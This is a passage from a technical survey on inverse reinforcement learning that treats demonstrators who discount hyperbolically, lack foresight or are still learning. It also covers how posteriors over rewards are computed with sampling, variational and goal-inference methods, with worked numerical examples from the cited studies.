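Even perfect agreement would show only that the model interprets behaviour as people do. Nobody knows what the walkers wanted, because the researchers drew the routes to illustrate two kinds of planning. Words like "donut" and "vegetarian" may also make people think of temptation by association, without any reasoning about discounting. The experiments support the claim that these explanations are natural, which matters because a standard IRL method can't consider them. But they don't show that the model would recover a real person's known preferences. Evans and colleagues call for more realistic tests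 and for standards other than human judgement.

### A promise to help a friend

Time inconsistency can also hide how much someone cares about a task. In a talk about the same work, Evans and colleagues describe a person who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off until it is too late. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and each remaining day after it is done adds R. If there are eight days, someone who promises on the first and works on the second gets six days of benefit. Without discounting, the work is worthwhile if R is above about 0.17.

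A time-consistent person would either do the work promptly or not promise to do it. If someone promises to help and then puts it off, an observer who assumes consistency has to conclude that helping is worth little to that person and that the promise was a mistake.

A naive discounter with k = 1 may care much more. On the day of the promise, the work is a day away, so its cost feels like 0.5 and the later benefits add up to 1.22R. Promising looks worthwhile if R is above 0.41. The next day, doing the work right away costs the full 1. Waiting another day saves 0.5 and gives up a benefit that feels like R/2, so the person waits whenever R is below 1. Anyone with R between 0.41 and 1 therefore promises sincerely but puts off the work when the day comes.

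Evans and colleagues compared an observer who assumes optimal planning with one who allows for naive discounting. Both inferred that helping the friend had a fairly low value, but the observer who allowed for discounting inferred a higher value.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

An observer who allows for discounting may still have the wrong explanation, because the person may instead fail to look far enough ahead, as in the model that Kim and colleagues fitted to road-crossing and driving. Suppose the woman walking to lunch doesn't discount but considers only the next four steps. From her starting point she notices the donut but not the café, so she heads for the shop. At the door the café is only two steps away, and she walks on to it because 12 is more than 6. Short foresight and hyperbolic discounting predict opposite choices at the door. Kim and colleagues' estimates of planning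 depth correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. This correlation suggests that the estimates measure something real about a person, but it doesn't show that limited foresight explains broken plans better than discounting does.

The hyperbolic curve can even come from a perfectly patient person who finds distant rewards hard to judge. Suppose the true rewards vary around 0 with variance v, and her estimate of a reward d steps away has an error with variance wd. If the rewards and errors are normally distributed, then by Bayes' rule she should multiply the estimate by v/(v + wd) = 1/(1 + kd), where k = w/v. She discounts distant rewards because her estimates of them are less reliable.

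Discounting is easier to measure if the observer already knows the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does this using the moments when someone switches from one action to another. The two actions should have equal Q-values at those moments, so the method searches for the discount function that minimizes the differences between them. In the lunch example, suppose the observer knows that the donut is worth 6 and the café 12, and sees the woman change her mind one step before the shop. Then 6/(1 + k) must equal 12/(1 + 3k), so k = 1. The observer could then use this k to infer unknown rewards in another setting, much as Reddy and colleagues learned people's beliefs from tasks with known goals. This assumes that she discounts the same way in both settings.

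### Which preference counts as her own?

The woman wants the café when she sets out but the donut when she reaches the shop. Even with a perfect model of her behaviour, an assistant still has to decide which wish to serve.

Evans and colleagues use her undiscounted rewards, which favour the café by 12 to 6. This has some appeal, because it ranks the options as she would, with hyperbolic discounting, when both are far enough away.

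But it can also overrule what she wants at every point in the walk. If the café were worth 7, its undiscounted reward would still be higher than the donut's. At the start of the walk, however, she would value the café at 1.17 and the donut at 1.5, and at the shop door she would value the café at 2.33 and the donut at 6. She would prefer the café only if she chose more than 11 steps before the shop. An assistant that takes her to the café treats all her impatience as a mistake, which nothing in her behaviour justifies.

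The preferences she has at the start of the walk are no more obviously the right ones, because they depend on where the walk happens to begin. If she discounts because distant rewards are hard to judge, her choice at the door may be better informed.

The dual-system model instead divides a person into system 1, which is fast and impulsive, and system 2, which is slower and considers the long term. Both systems persist over time, whereas a hyperbolic model has a new self at every step. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, points out that we can then say whether an intervention helps someone, if we assume that system 2's utility is the person's true utility.

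In this model, system 2 makes the choices but pays a price for self-control. Each action a is worth

r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a\* is the action that system 1 likes best, and ψ is the cost of resisting it. Suppose a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The donut then scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the person chooses kale if ψ is below 2. When choosing a snack for tomorrow, each system applies its own discount factor. If these are 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, tomorrow's donut is less tempting today and the person chooses kale if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 orders kale for tomorrow but eats a donut today.

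Peysakhovich tested inference with simulated walkers whose true rewards were known. From the corner of the map, they walked around the donut to reach the kale, but they ate the donut if they started close to it. A standard IRL method wrongly inferred that they liked donuts, even when given 50 walks from every starting square and the true discount rates. With the correct dual-system model, the observer learned that only system 1 liked donuts. In one version of the model, system 1 foresees system 2's interventions, and in another it doesn't. Fitting the second version to walkers that followed the first again gave the wrong preferences, although the opposite mismatch got the order of the preferences right.

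Unlike the experiments with human judges, this is a test of recovery. However, the successful observer used the same model that generated the walks, and the analysis assumed which self was the true one. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut is part of a good life could accept the fitted model and reject the advice based on it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, also treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, and show what happens when an online platform assumes that users' behaviour reflects what they want. In their model, system 1 sometimes carries the user on to the next item whether or not system 2 has had enough. Suppose a user wants five videos on average, each worth 0.5 more than anything else she could be doing, and loses 1 on every video after that. If system 1 has a one-in-two chance of taking over after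 each video, she watches six on average and ends up 1.5 better off. If the platform makes its videos more gripping and the chance rises to three in four, she watches eight on average and ends up 0.5 worse off. The platform may take the longer sessions as a sign that she is happier, but in the model system 2 decides whether to visit at all, so she stops coming.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them. They don't recommend removing everything that appeals to system 1. In their analogy, refilling the salad is fine, and a party with no chips isn't ideal.

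People may also change their behaviour because they know an algorithm is learning from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but lets distracting music play for longer. A platform that profits from listening time will recommend the distracting music unless she refuses it often enough. If it plays for twice as long as calm music, for example, she must refuse it more than half the time before calm music becomes more profitable. Her refusals are then partly an attempt to influence later recommendations, so an observer who treats each one as a simple choice between songs will misjudge her tastes.

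An assistant doesn't always have to choose between a person's conflicting plans. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interests, suggests that helping people correct such inconsistencies could be part of an adviser's job. At the start of the walk to lunch, an assistant could mention the detour and let the woman choose.

Her response would also be evidence about which self she sides with. As Peysakhovich notes, people pay to restrict their own later choices, for example by hiring a trainer to get them out of bed at 6 a.m. Someone who pays for this shows that she wants to follow her earlier plan. But a naive person sees no need for such help, so turning it down doesn't mean she would rather have the donut.

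## Allowing for a demonstrator who is still learning

The woman who gives in to a donut knows how much she values it, but someone in her first week at the office doesn't yet know how much she likes the café. Her early lunches are therefore partly experiments.

People also learn while supplying data on purpose. Giles and Chan point out that a person demonstrating a task to a robot often improves during the session as they work out how the equipment behaves. People who label images or rank a robot's attempts may misread the instructions at first and understand them after more examples.

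In the standard likelihood, the order of the choices makes no difference. For a learner, the probability of each choice depends on what happened after the earlier ones:

P(actions | R) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, her experience before t, R)

A fixed false belief needs only one wrong model for the whole record, but a learner needs a new model after every experience.

### One simulated learner for each candidate reward

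Giles and Chan compute this likelihood by simulating a separate learner for every candidate reward function. All the simulated learners start with the same estimates. For each recorded trajectory, the observer takes four steps:

1. Work out each simulated learner's policy from its current estimates.
2. Add the log-probability of the recorded actions under that policy to the candidate's score.
3. Fill in the rewards that the demonstrator would have received on this trajectory if the candidate were right.
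4. Update the simulated learner's estimates with those rewards.

The observer scores before updating because the real demonstrator hadn't yet had the experience when she acted. At the end, the observer normalises the scores as on any grid.

Each simulated learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values, which starts at zero, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. After a trajectory, it adjusts the estimate for each state and action on the path:

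new estimate = [N × old estimate + target] / (N + 1)

N is the number of visits so far, so early experiences count most. The target depends on the type of learner. In direct evaluation, it is the discounted reward the learner collected from that point to the end of the trajectory. In Q-learning, it is the reward from the next step plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. A number λ between 0 and 1 blends the two, with Q-learning at 0 and direct evaluation at 1.

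The observer doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function, since the demonstrator hasn't solved it either. But the observer has to see what happened after each action and know what the demonstrator believed at the start and how she learns.

### Apples, bananas and a faulty machine

Giles and Chan's smallest example has two actions and two kinds of fruit. It is like a vending machine where button A gives an apple and button B gives a banana, but the machine sometimes mixes them up. The observer sees which button the person presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit she likes. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other fruit −1, and β is 2.

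If she knows the machine well and likes apples, she presses A 98% of the time when there are no mix-ups, and 83% of the time when 30% of the fruit comes out wrong. If half of it comes out wrong, the two buttons do the same thing. She then presses each button half the time whichever fruit she prefers, so the observer can't learn her preference even from a thousand presses.

A newcomer is equally likely to press A or B first, so the observer learns nothing from that press either. Suppose she presses A, gets a banana, and uses that one result as her estimate for A. If she likes bananas, she now rates A at 1 and B still at 0, so she presses A again with a probability of 88%. If she likes apples, she rates A at −1, and the probability is 12%. If she switches to B, the odds that she prefers apples rise from even to about 7 to 1.

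This calculation doesn't depend on the mix-up rate, so the method works even when the buttons do nothing. This is because the newcomer wrongly thinks they do something, and her reaction to a chance result shows what she prefers. If she suspected that the machine was random, she would react less and reveal less. If the machine is reliable, the experienced user is the better source, because each of her presses is strong evidence of her preferences, while the newcomer's first press provides none.

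### Where learners reveal more

Giles and Chan then built a decision problem in which four reward functions lead a settled demonstrator to behave the same way. They used reward shaping, which adds a bonus for being in a state and takes it back when the person leaves, so no course of action gains overall. A learner meets these bonuses and penalties one at a time and can react to each before finding out that they cancel. In ten runs of 500 trajectories each, the posterior probability of the true reward function rose to 100% for a learner with β = 5 but stayed at the prior of 25% for a settled demonstrator.

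That environment was designed to make the settled demonstrator do badly. A fairer test used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole to avoid and two squares that each had a whole-number reward from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible reward combinations. Moves sometimes went sideways by accident. To compare demonstrators, the researchers estimated mutual information, which is how much watching a demonstrator reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward, on average. Learners could reduce it more when choices were noisy (β = 2), but settled demonstrators reduced it more when choices were less noisy (β = 10).

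In randomly generated problems with three to six states and 16 candidate rewards, a single trajectory from a learner was less informative than one from a settled demonstrator, but 200 trajectories from a learner were more informative than 200 from a settled demonstrator. In most cases, the learner's trajectories became more informative in total within the first 30. Giles and Chan argue that a settled demonstrator keeps revealing the same very informative fact, what she thinks is best, while each change in a learner's behaviour reveals a different, smaller piece of information about something she has just experienced.

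### When the observer is wrong about the learning

In all these comparisons, the observer has the correct model of how the demonstrator learns. When the observer in the 5 × 5 grid treated a learner as settled, the probability it assigned to the true reward function was barely above the prior of 4% after 181 trajectories. Treating a settled demonstrator as a learner was also little better than having no data, so it is not safe to assume by default that every demonstrator is learning.

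When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the earliest trajectories were the most misleading. Later ones were more useful because by then the learner was behaving more like the expert the observer assumed it to be.

Getting the details of the learning wrong did less harm than ignoring learning altogether, except at the most mismatched values of λ, which did as badly. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, the true reward function got a posterior of at least 20% for every λ from 0 to 0.8 that the observer assumed. Twenty per cent is five times the prior, though it leaves most of the probability on wrong answers. The test was also an easy one, since λ only affects how the learner credits a reward to earlier actions. The observer still knew the demonstrator's β, her starting estimates and how quickly she updated them. A real newcomer might also learn where to eat by asking a colleague,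 and changing λ would not account for that.

### What an observer can guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can recover from two kinds of learner with weaker assumptions about the learning and without simulating it.

A no-regret learner's mistakes become rare. Her regret after T choices is the reward she would have collected by taking the best action every time, minus the reward she did collect. This regret must stay below a function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The definition doesn't otherwise restrict her behaviour.

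A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann rule to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards. Her β is fixed, so she keeps making random errors even when her estimates are right.

The observer produces a new reward estimate at every step, and the researchers measure the estimate's error in three ways. Best-response distance is the reward someone would lose by always taking the action the estimate ranks highest. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards imply under the Boltzmann rule. The third and strictest measure is the largest error in the value of any action. An observer succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, T.

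| What the observer has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The probability of every action | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action without statistical estimation. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Acting on that estimate means repeating the learner's choices one step late, so the observer loses what the learner lost, which is at most f(T). Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the first step, when there is nothing to copy, adds at most 1, for a total loss of at most 1 + f(T). In a task with several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

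This is imitation, so if the newcomer's favourite café closes, the estimate doesn't show where she would like to go instead. No method can guarantee more than this for a no-regret learner. Suppose she eats at café A on her first day and every day after. She has no regret whether A is the only good café or all the cafés are equally good. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so any estimate must be substantially wrong every day in at least one of them.

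A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing every option now and then, so the observer can count how often she picks each one and reverse the Boltzmann rule to get the differences in reward. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster. The method pools all her choices regardless of order. This works in the long run because her early experiments become a small share of the total, but it was the problem with the newcomer's first twenty lunches. The observer has to know β, and the guarantee only starts once the learner has tried every option.

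The cases the table lists as conjectured are partly settled, at least in a task with a single state. If every estimated value is within d of the truth, the action that looks best can't be more than 2d worse than the real best, so counting eventually finds the best action too. There is still no proof of a bound of about β√(T × number of actions) that doesn't get worse when the learner rarely picks one of the actions.

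### Learners whose method is known

The impossibility result covers no-regret learners in general, but an observer who knows the learner's method can do better. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied this for multi-armed bandits, tasks where a learner discovers the rewards of several options by trying them. They note that Russell, in his 1998 formulation, already asked whether an observer could determine rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

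One of their learners tries all the options in turn, and drops one when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the moment when she drops an option shows roughly how bad it is:

gap ≈ 2√(2 log T / n)

Here n is how many times she has tried the option, and T is the total number of choices she plans to make. With T = 10,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, dropping an option after 100 tries implies a gap of 0.86, and dropping it after 400 implies a gap of 0.43.

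The worst options are the hardest to value because the demonstrator drops them soonest. Guo and colleagues proved that no method can make the error shrink faster than 1/√n. They also give an example of a learner who has low regret but reveals almost nothing. She tries every option on a fixed timetable and then commits to the one that did best, and the timetable is the same however large the gaps between the options are.

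Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim instead to recover the learner's current beliefs, and don't need to know her exact method. They assume that her chance of choosing an option rises in a known way with her estimate of its reward relative to her uncertainty. The observer can work out the uncertainty from how often she has tried each option, then solve for the gaps between her estimates. If one bad meal has convinced her that B is awful, this method correctly recovers that belief, but an assistant would still have to find out whether she'd like B on a better day.

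The method also needs a lot of data. The simulations estimated choice probabilities from blocks of 500 to 2,000 choices, far more than an observer would usually have for everyday decisions such as what someone eats for lunch. Once the learner picks one option nearly every time, very different gaps in value between the options produce almost the same behaviour, so the observer learns little more about the size of the gap.

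### Reading the reward from an improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) covers tasks that, unlike bandits, involve sequences of states. Its example is a French visitor watching a Japanese friend learn a board game that nobody can explain to him. He can infer the aim of the game from how her play improves, and might end up playing better than she does.

Their model assumes that each new policy π₂ is the Boltzmann rule applied to the soft Q-values of the old policy π₁. The logarithm of π₂ then gives those Q-values up to a constant in each state, and the Bellman equation turns them into a reward:

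R(s, a) = (1/β) [log π₂(a | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) KL(π₁, π₂ at s′)]

The recovered reward differs from the true reward only by shaping, so it has the same best policy. In a small grid, two successive policies from the demonstrator scored −19.7 and 0.72, and an agent trained on the reward recovered from them scored 5.68, the maximum.

That test gave the observer the exact policies. Jacq and colleagues also tried inferring the policies from 1,000 recorded steps after each improvement. The observer beat three of four kinds of learner but did slightly worse than a Q-learner, which doesn't improve in the way the model assumes. On three of four simulated robots, the observer did clearly better than the learner's last recorded performance, partly because the researchers had stopped the learners early. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it did worse than the learner had at the start. The researchers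 suspect that the hopper fell over so often in early training that the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) argue that a model in which every policy is better than the last fits human learning poorly, because people have setbacks as they learn. They instead assume that the learner changes her policy in the direction that seems to increase her reward, and they look for the reward weights that best predict those changes.

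Either way, the observer first has to estimate a policy that keeps changing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) group consecutive trajectories into bundles and fit one policy to each. A larger bundle contains more data, but the learner changes more within it. Their method suits learners who change slowly and requires the observer to know how large each adjustment is.

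### Helping someone find out what she likes

An assistant may need to act before the demonstrator has finished learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person requests an option and a robot decides which one she gets. She experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

If a person already knows what she likes and only slips occasionally, the robot should give her whatever she has requested most often. This rule can fail if she is still learning. Suppose she tries B, gets an unusually poor result, and asks for A the next time. Once A is her most frequent request, the robot keeps giving her A, so she learns nothing new about B and keeps asking for A. Chan and colleagues proved that this can continue forever, even if B is better. A robot can avoid this problem by making her try every option from time to time, provided that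 she most often requests whatever has worked best so far.

In a simulation of 50 rounds with four options that each paid 0 or 1, one learner chose the option with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A robot with the correct model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she was an expert lowered it by 3.95. Some wrong models of learning also left her worse off than no help. However, a robot trained to help this learner also helped the three other imperfect learners in the study, so a rough model of learning may sometimes be enough.

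Jacq and colleagues' method requires a learner who improves, but one of the easiest learners to help in Chan and colleagues' study never does. She repeats a choice after a payoff of 1 and switches at random after a 0, so she never settles on the best option. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what payoff she just received. With its help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. When a robot is helping, how clearly a person's choices reveal her payoffs can therefore matter more than how well she learns from them.

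### Practise first, or record the practice?

Experimenters often let people practise before collecting demonstrations. Giles and Chan's results support this, because the early trajectories most misled an observer who assumed the demonstrator had stopped learning. Letting people practise first is sensible when practice is easy to arrange and the main aim is to infer what an experienced person would do.

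Practice can't correct a belief the person never tests, such as the student's belief that café B is shut. An experimenter who wants settled demonstrators should therefore make sure they try all the options, as Chan and colleagues' robot does, rather than just wait until their behaviour stops changing.

Sometimes the only available demonstrations come from someone who is still learning. A film service, for example, can't ask new subscribers to spend a month finding out what they like before it starts making suggestions. Modelling the learning is also useful when the observer needs to know about options that an expert would never choose. To model learning, the observer also needs a record of what followed each action, because a switch from A to B is hard to interpret without knowing the outcome of A.

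The case for relying on such a model is still weak, because all the experiments above used simulated learners and nobody knows which learning rule a given person follows. Giles and Chan suggest treating the rule as unknown, which would add another parameter to the grid. A cautious experimenter could let people practise, record everything, and infer the rewards from the later demonstrations first. If no plausible learning rule can explain the practice sessions with those same rewards, either the learning model is wrong or the person was still learning when the later recordings began.

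## Computing the posterior when a grid is too large

Each human weakness that the observer allows for adds unknowns to the grid, which increases both the number of combinations and the planning needed for each one.

Random sampling evaluates only some of the combinations of parameter values. Working with Q-values instead of rewards removes most of the planning. Variational methods reduce both the number of combinations evaluated and the amount of planning, but they only approximate the shape of the posterior. An observer can also plan less by assuming that the demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead. With millions of parameters, researchers have usually given up on computing the posterior and looked for a single reward function that fits well.

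### Sampling rewards one step at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the grid with a random walk through the possible reward functions. In the long run, the walk spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability, so the observer can average over the places it visits. Ramachandran and Amir called their version PolicyWalk:

1. Start with random rewards and find the best policy for them.
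2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, in which one reward is slightly higher or lower.
3. Work out the old policy's Q-values under the new rewards. If another action now beats the policy's choice in some state, plan again, starting from the old policy.
4. Move to the new rewards with probability min(1, new posterior / old posterior). Otherwise stay put.
5. Go back to step 2.

The walk therefore accepts a proposal half the time if it is half as probable as the current rewards. The total in Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to calculate it. A small change in the rewards usually changes the best policy only slightly, so replanning takes only a few rounds of policy iteration.

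The small steps can also trap the walk. Suppose a man turns into a side street on ten lunchtimes in a row. The street has a bakery and a florist, and the observer can't see which one he enters. Each shop is worth either 0 or 10 to him, and the prior probability that it is worth 10 is 1%. The detour lowers his reward by 3, and β is 1. A grid needs only four points here, and it gives a probability of 49.7% that he likes only the bakery, 49.7% that he likes only the florist, and 0.5% that he likes both.

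A walk that changes one reward at a time has to pass through "both" or "neither" to get from "only the bakery" to "only the florist". It accepts a move to "both" once in 99 proposals, and almost never accepts a move to "neither", because nothing would then explain the detour. Crossing takes about 400 steps on average. After 100 steps there is a 78% chance that the walk hasn't crossed, and an observer who stopped there would be almost sure that the man likes whichever shop the walk started with. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, crossing would take about 4,000 steps.

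Starting several walks in different places can reveal the other explanation. But if no walk crosses from one explanation to the other, the share of walks that end at each explanation depends on where they started and doesn't measure how probable that explanation is.

Ramachandran and Amir say the posterior typically has several peaks. They proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly, but only for a uniform prior and rewards no larger than roughly 1 divided by the number of states. They argue that the limit on rewards is no real restriction, because the observer can scale the rewards up afterwards. At a fixed β, however, rewards this small make the demonstrator's choices nearly random. The posterior is then fairly flat, with no regions of much lower probability for the walk to cross, so the proof doesn't cover the cases where a walk is likely to get stuck.

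### From Q-values back to rewards

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ordinary Bayesian IRL may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Its own sampler, ValueWalk, moves among Q-values instead of rewards. The Boltzmann rule gives the likelihood directly from the Q-values, and the Bellman equation, rearranged, gives the rewards:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

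In the first café example, turning in had a Q-value of 5, and the lunch that followed was worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75 on average. The reward for turning in is 5 − 0.8 × 8.75 = −2, which is the penalty for queuing. This last step takes one subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem.

The simpler calculation also makes it easy to find the direction in which the posterior rises. ValueWalk uses that direction to make longer, better-aimed moves with a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk when states are discrete, and it also works when they are continuous.

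In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller found another way to avoid repeated planning, which Rawat and Rust describe. They estimated the policy directly from how often people made each choice in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the observer solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once and can then test any weights without planning again. However, the estimated frequencies are noisy, which makes the estimated weights less precise.

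### Fitting a simpler distribution

Sampling still gets slow when there are many unknowns. Variational inference replaces sampling with a search. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, describe choosing a family of simple distributions and then finding the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence.

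*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of numbers that determines the correlations with other Q-values. The correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between Q-values, and because the Bellman equation links each Q-value to those that follow it. Training adjusts the network to minimise

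−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(fitted distribution of rewards, prior)

The first term falls as the network predicts the demonstrator's actions better, and the second grows as the inferred rewards move away from the prior. The rewards are computed by the same subtraction as in ValueWalk, so training doesn't involve solving a planning problem for each candidate reward.

The likelihood has to allow for uncertainty about the Q-values. With two actions, if the difference between their Q-values has mean m and variance v, the method uses the approximation

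P(action with the higher mean) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

At β = 1 and m = 1, this gives the usual 73% when v = 0 but only 66% when v = 4. A second approximation handles the maximum in the Bellman equation, because the larger of two normally distributed values isn't normally distributed.

The researchers tested the method on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, using five demonstrations of five steps each, with 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. The method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. AVRIL, an earlier variational method, underestimates its uncertainty because it keeps a single estimate of the Q-values.

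They also compared policies based on the average inferred reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour 100. The new method scored 71, ValueWalk 75 and AVRIL −22. The gap between the first two was wider for cautious policies, which aim to do well even under the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior. By that standard the new method scored 50 and ValueWalk 62, which suggests that the fitted distribution is less accurate about unlikely rewards.

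The same method learned two Atari games from screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

Zhou and colleagues note that a single normal distribution, which has only one peak, poorly approximates distributions that have several. In the side-street example, it would have to concentrate on one shop or spread across values that neither explanation supports. The simulated demonstrators in the calibration test also followed the Boltzmann rule that the observer assumed, so the intervals may be much less trustworthy for someone who is tempted or misinformed.

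### Following a plan as it unfolds

An observer can also avoid some planning if the demonstrator herself doesn't plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that she searches for a while, follows the best partial plan she has found, and searches again when it runs out. The length of each search and the order in which she considers possibilities are random.

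This model can explain plans that fail. In one puzzle, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a coloured gem. It uses its first key on a door close to the blue gem, without noticing that it needs two other keys first. A perfect planner would not do this, but an agent that stopped planning early might, and the mistake is good evidence that the agent wants the blue gem.

Their algorithm is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of weighted hypotheses and updates them as each observation arrives. Each hypothesis, called a particle, combines a goal with a partial plan:

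1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior.
2. Extend a particle's plan only if it has run out or doesn't cover the current state.
3. Raise the weight of particles whose plans predicted what happened, and lower the others.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weakest. Then try some new goals and plans suggested by recent observations, in case the right one was dropped too early.

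The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions. The main tests used ten particles per goal and didn't need the new suggestions in step 4. Standard Bayesian IRL computes an exact posterior from Boltzmann policies. In the last column, it was given the demonstrator's route in advance and concentrated its planning there, which would be impossible in real use.

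| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Monte Carlo | Standard Bayesian IRL | Standard, with the route in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did badly in the three larger tasks mostly because its planning hadn't converged. In the gem puzzle, it averaged 154 seconds per action, versus 0.9 for sequential Monte Carlo. When it was given the route in advance, it was the more accurate method in all four tasks by this stage. The table is therefore strong evidence that the new method saves computation, but it doesn't show that limited planning is a better model of the demonstrator.

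Tests with people are more informative about the model. On ten gem-puzzle routes, its inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, against 0.51 for standard Bayesian IRL with advance access. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people solving the puzzles, and the algorithm ranked the right goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words. This second test is a small pilot, but it checks whether the algorithm can recover real people's known goals, which most of the experiments on flawed demonstrators do not.

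The observer chose from at most 20 listed goals, but a real person's goal is rarely on such a list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends the approach by having the observer propose goals based on what it has just seen. For example, if someone stacks the letter "i" on "n", the observer might add "pink" to the words it considers as possible goals.

### Hypotheses from a language model

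Language models can suggest hypotheses about everyday behaviour, so researchers don't have to list them by hand. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose a few possible goals, beliefs or observations, and to estimate the probabilities that link them, such as how likely a person with a certain belief is to take a certain action. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. At the time, it achieved the best results on several tests of reasoning about mental states.

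The system also decides which mental states to include. It scores each model by

−(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

where α sets the penalty for complexity. It adds a variable only if the score rises, so it prefers models that give a confident answer whether or not the answer is correct. For the woman who walks past the open café, a model without her beliefs is almost sure that she doesn't prefer the café, while one that includes them is undecided. The larger model is less certain and more complex, so the scoring rule rejects it.

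Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use language models mainly for the likelihood of each action, given a goal and a belief. They trained a small model on 1,000 synthetic household videos, then used the change in its predictions to adjust a much larger model:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

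If training doubles the small model's probability that someone who wants milk opens the fridge, this formula doubles the large model's weight on that action before normalising. The observer adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions under each explanation and picks the explanation with the highest total.

MMToM-QA has 600 questions about 134 videos of someone looking for objects in a simulated home. Half the questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goals. The method answered 81.3% correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier system, while people answered 93.0% correctly. The largest model without the adjustment, which had 405 billion parameters, answered 69.4% correctly. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on the same kind of simulated household.

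These scores show that the likelihoods are good enough to pick between given explanations for a search, but not how well the method would recover preferences. Someone looking for a glass has one goal, whereas a reward function must specify how much she would give up for it. The scores also don't measure whether judgements the method makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Newer language models may close the gap with people, but even a perfect score wouldn't answer either question.

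### A reward for every road

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the study of 110 million trips, shows that IRL can scale to a road network with about 200 million states. Its largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including one for every stretch of road, and the final training took 1.4 GPU-years.

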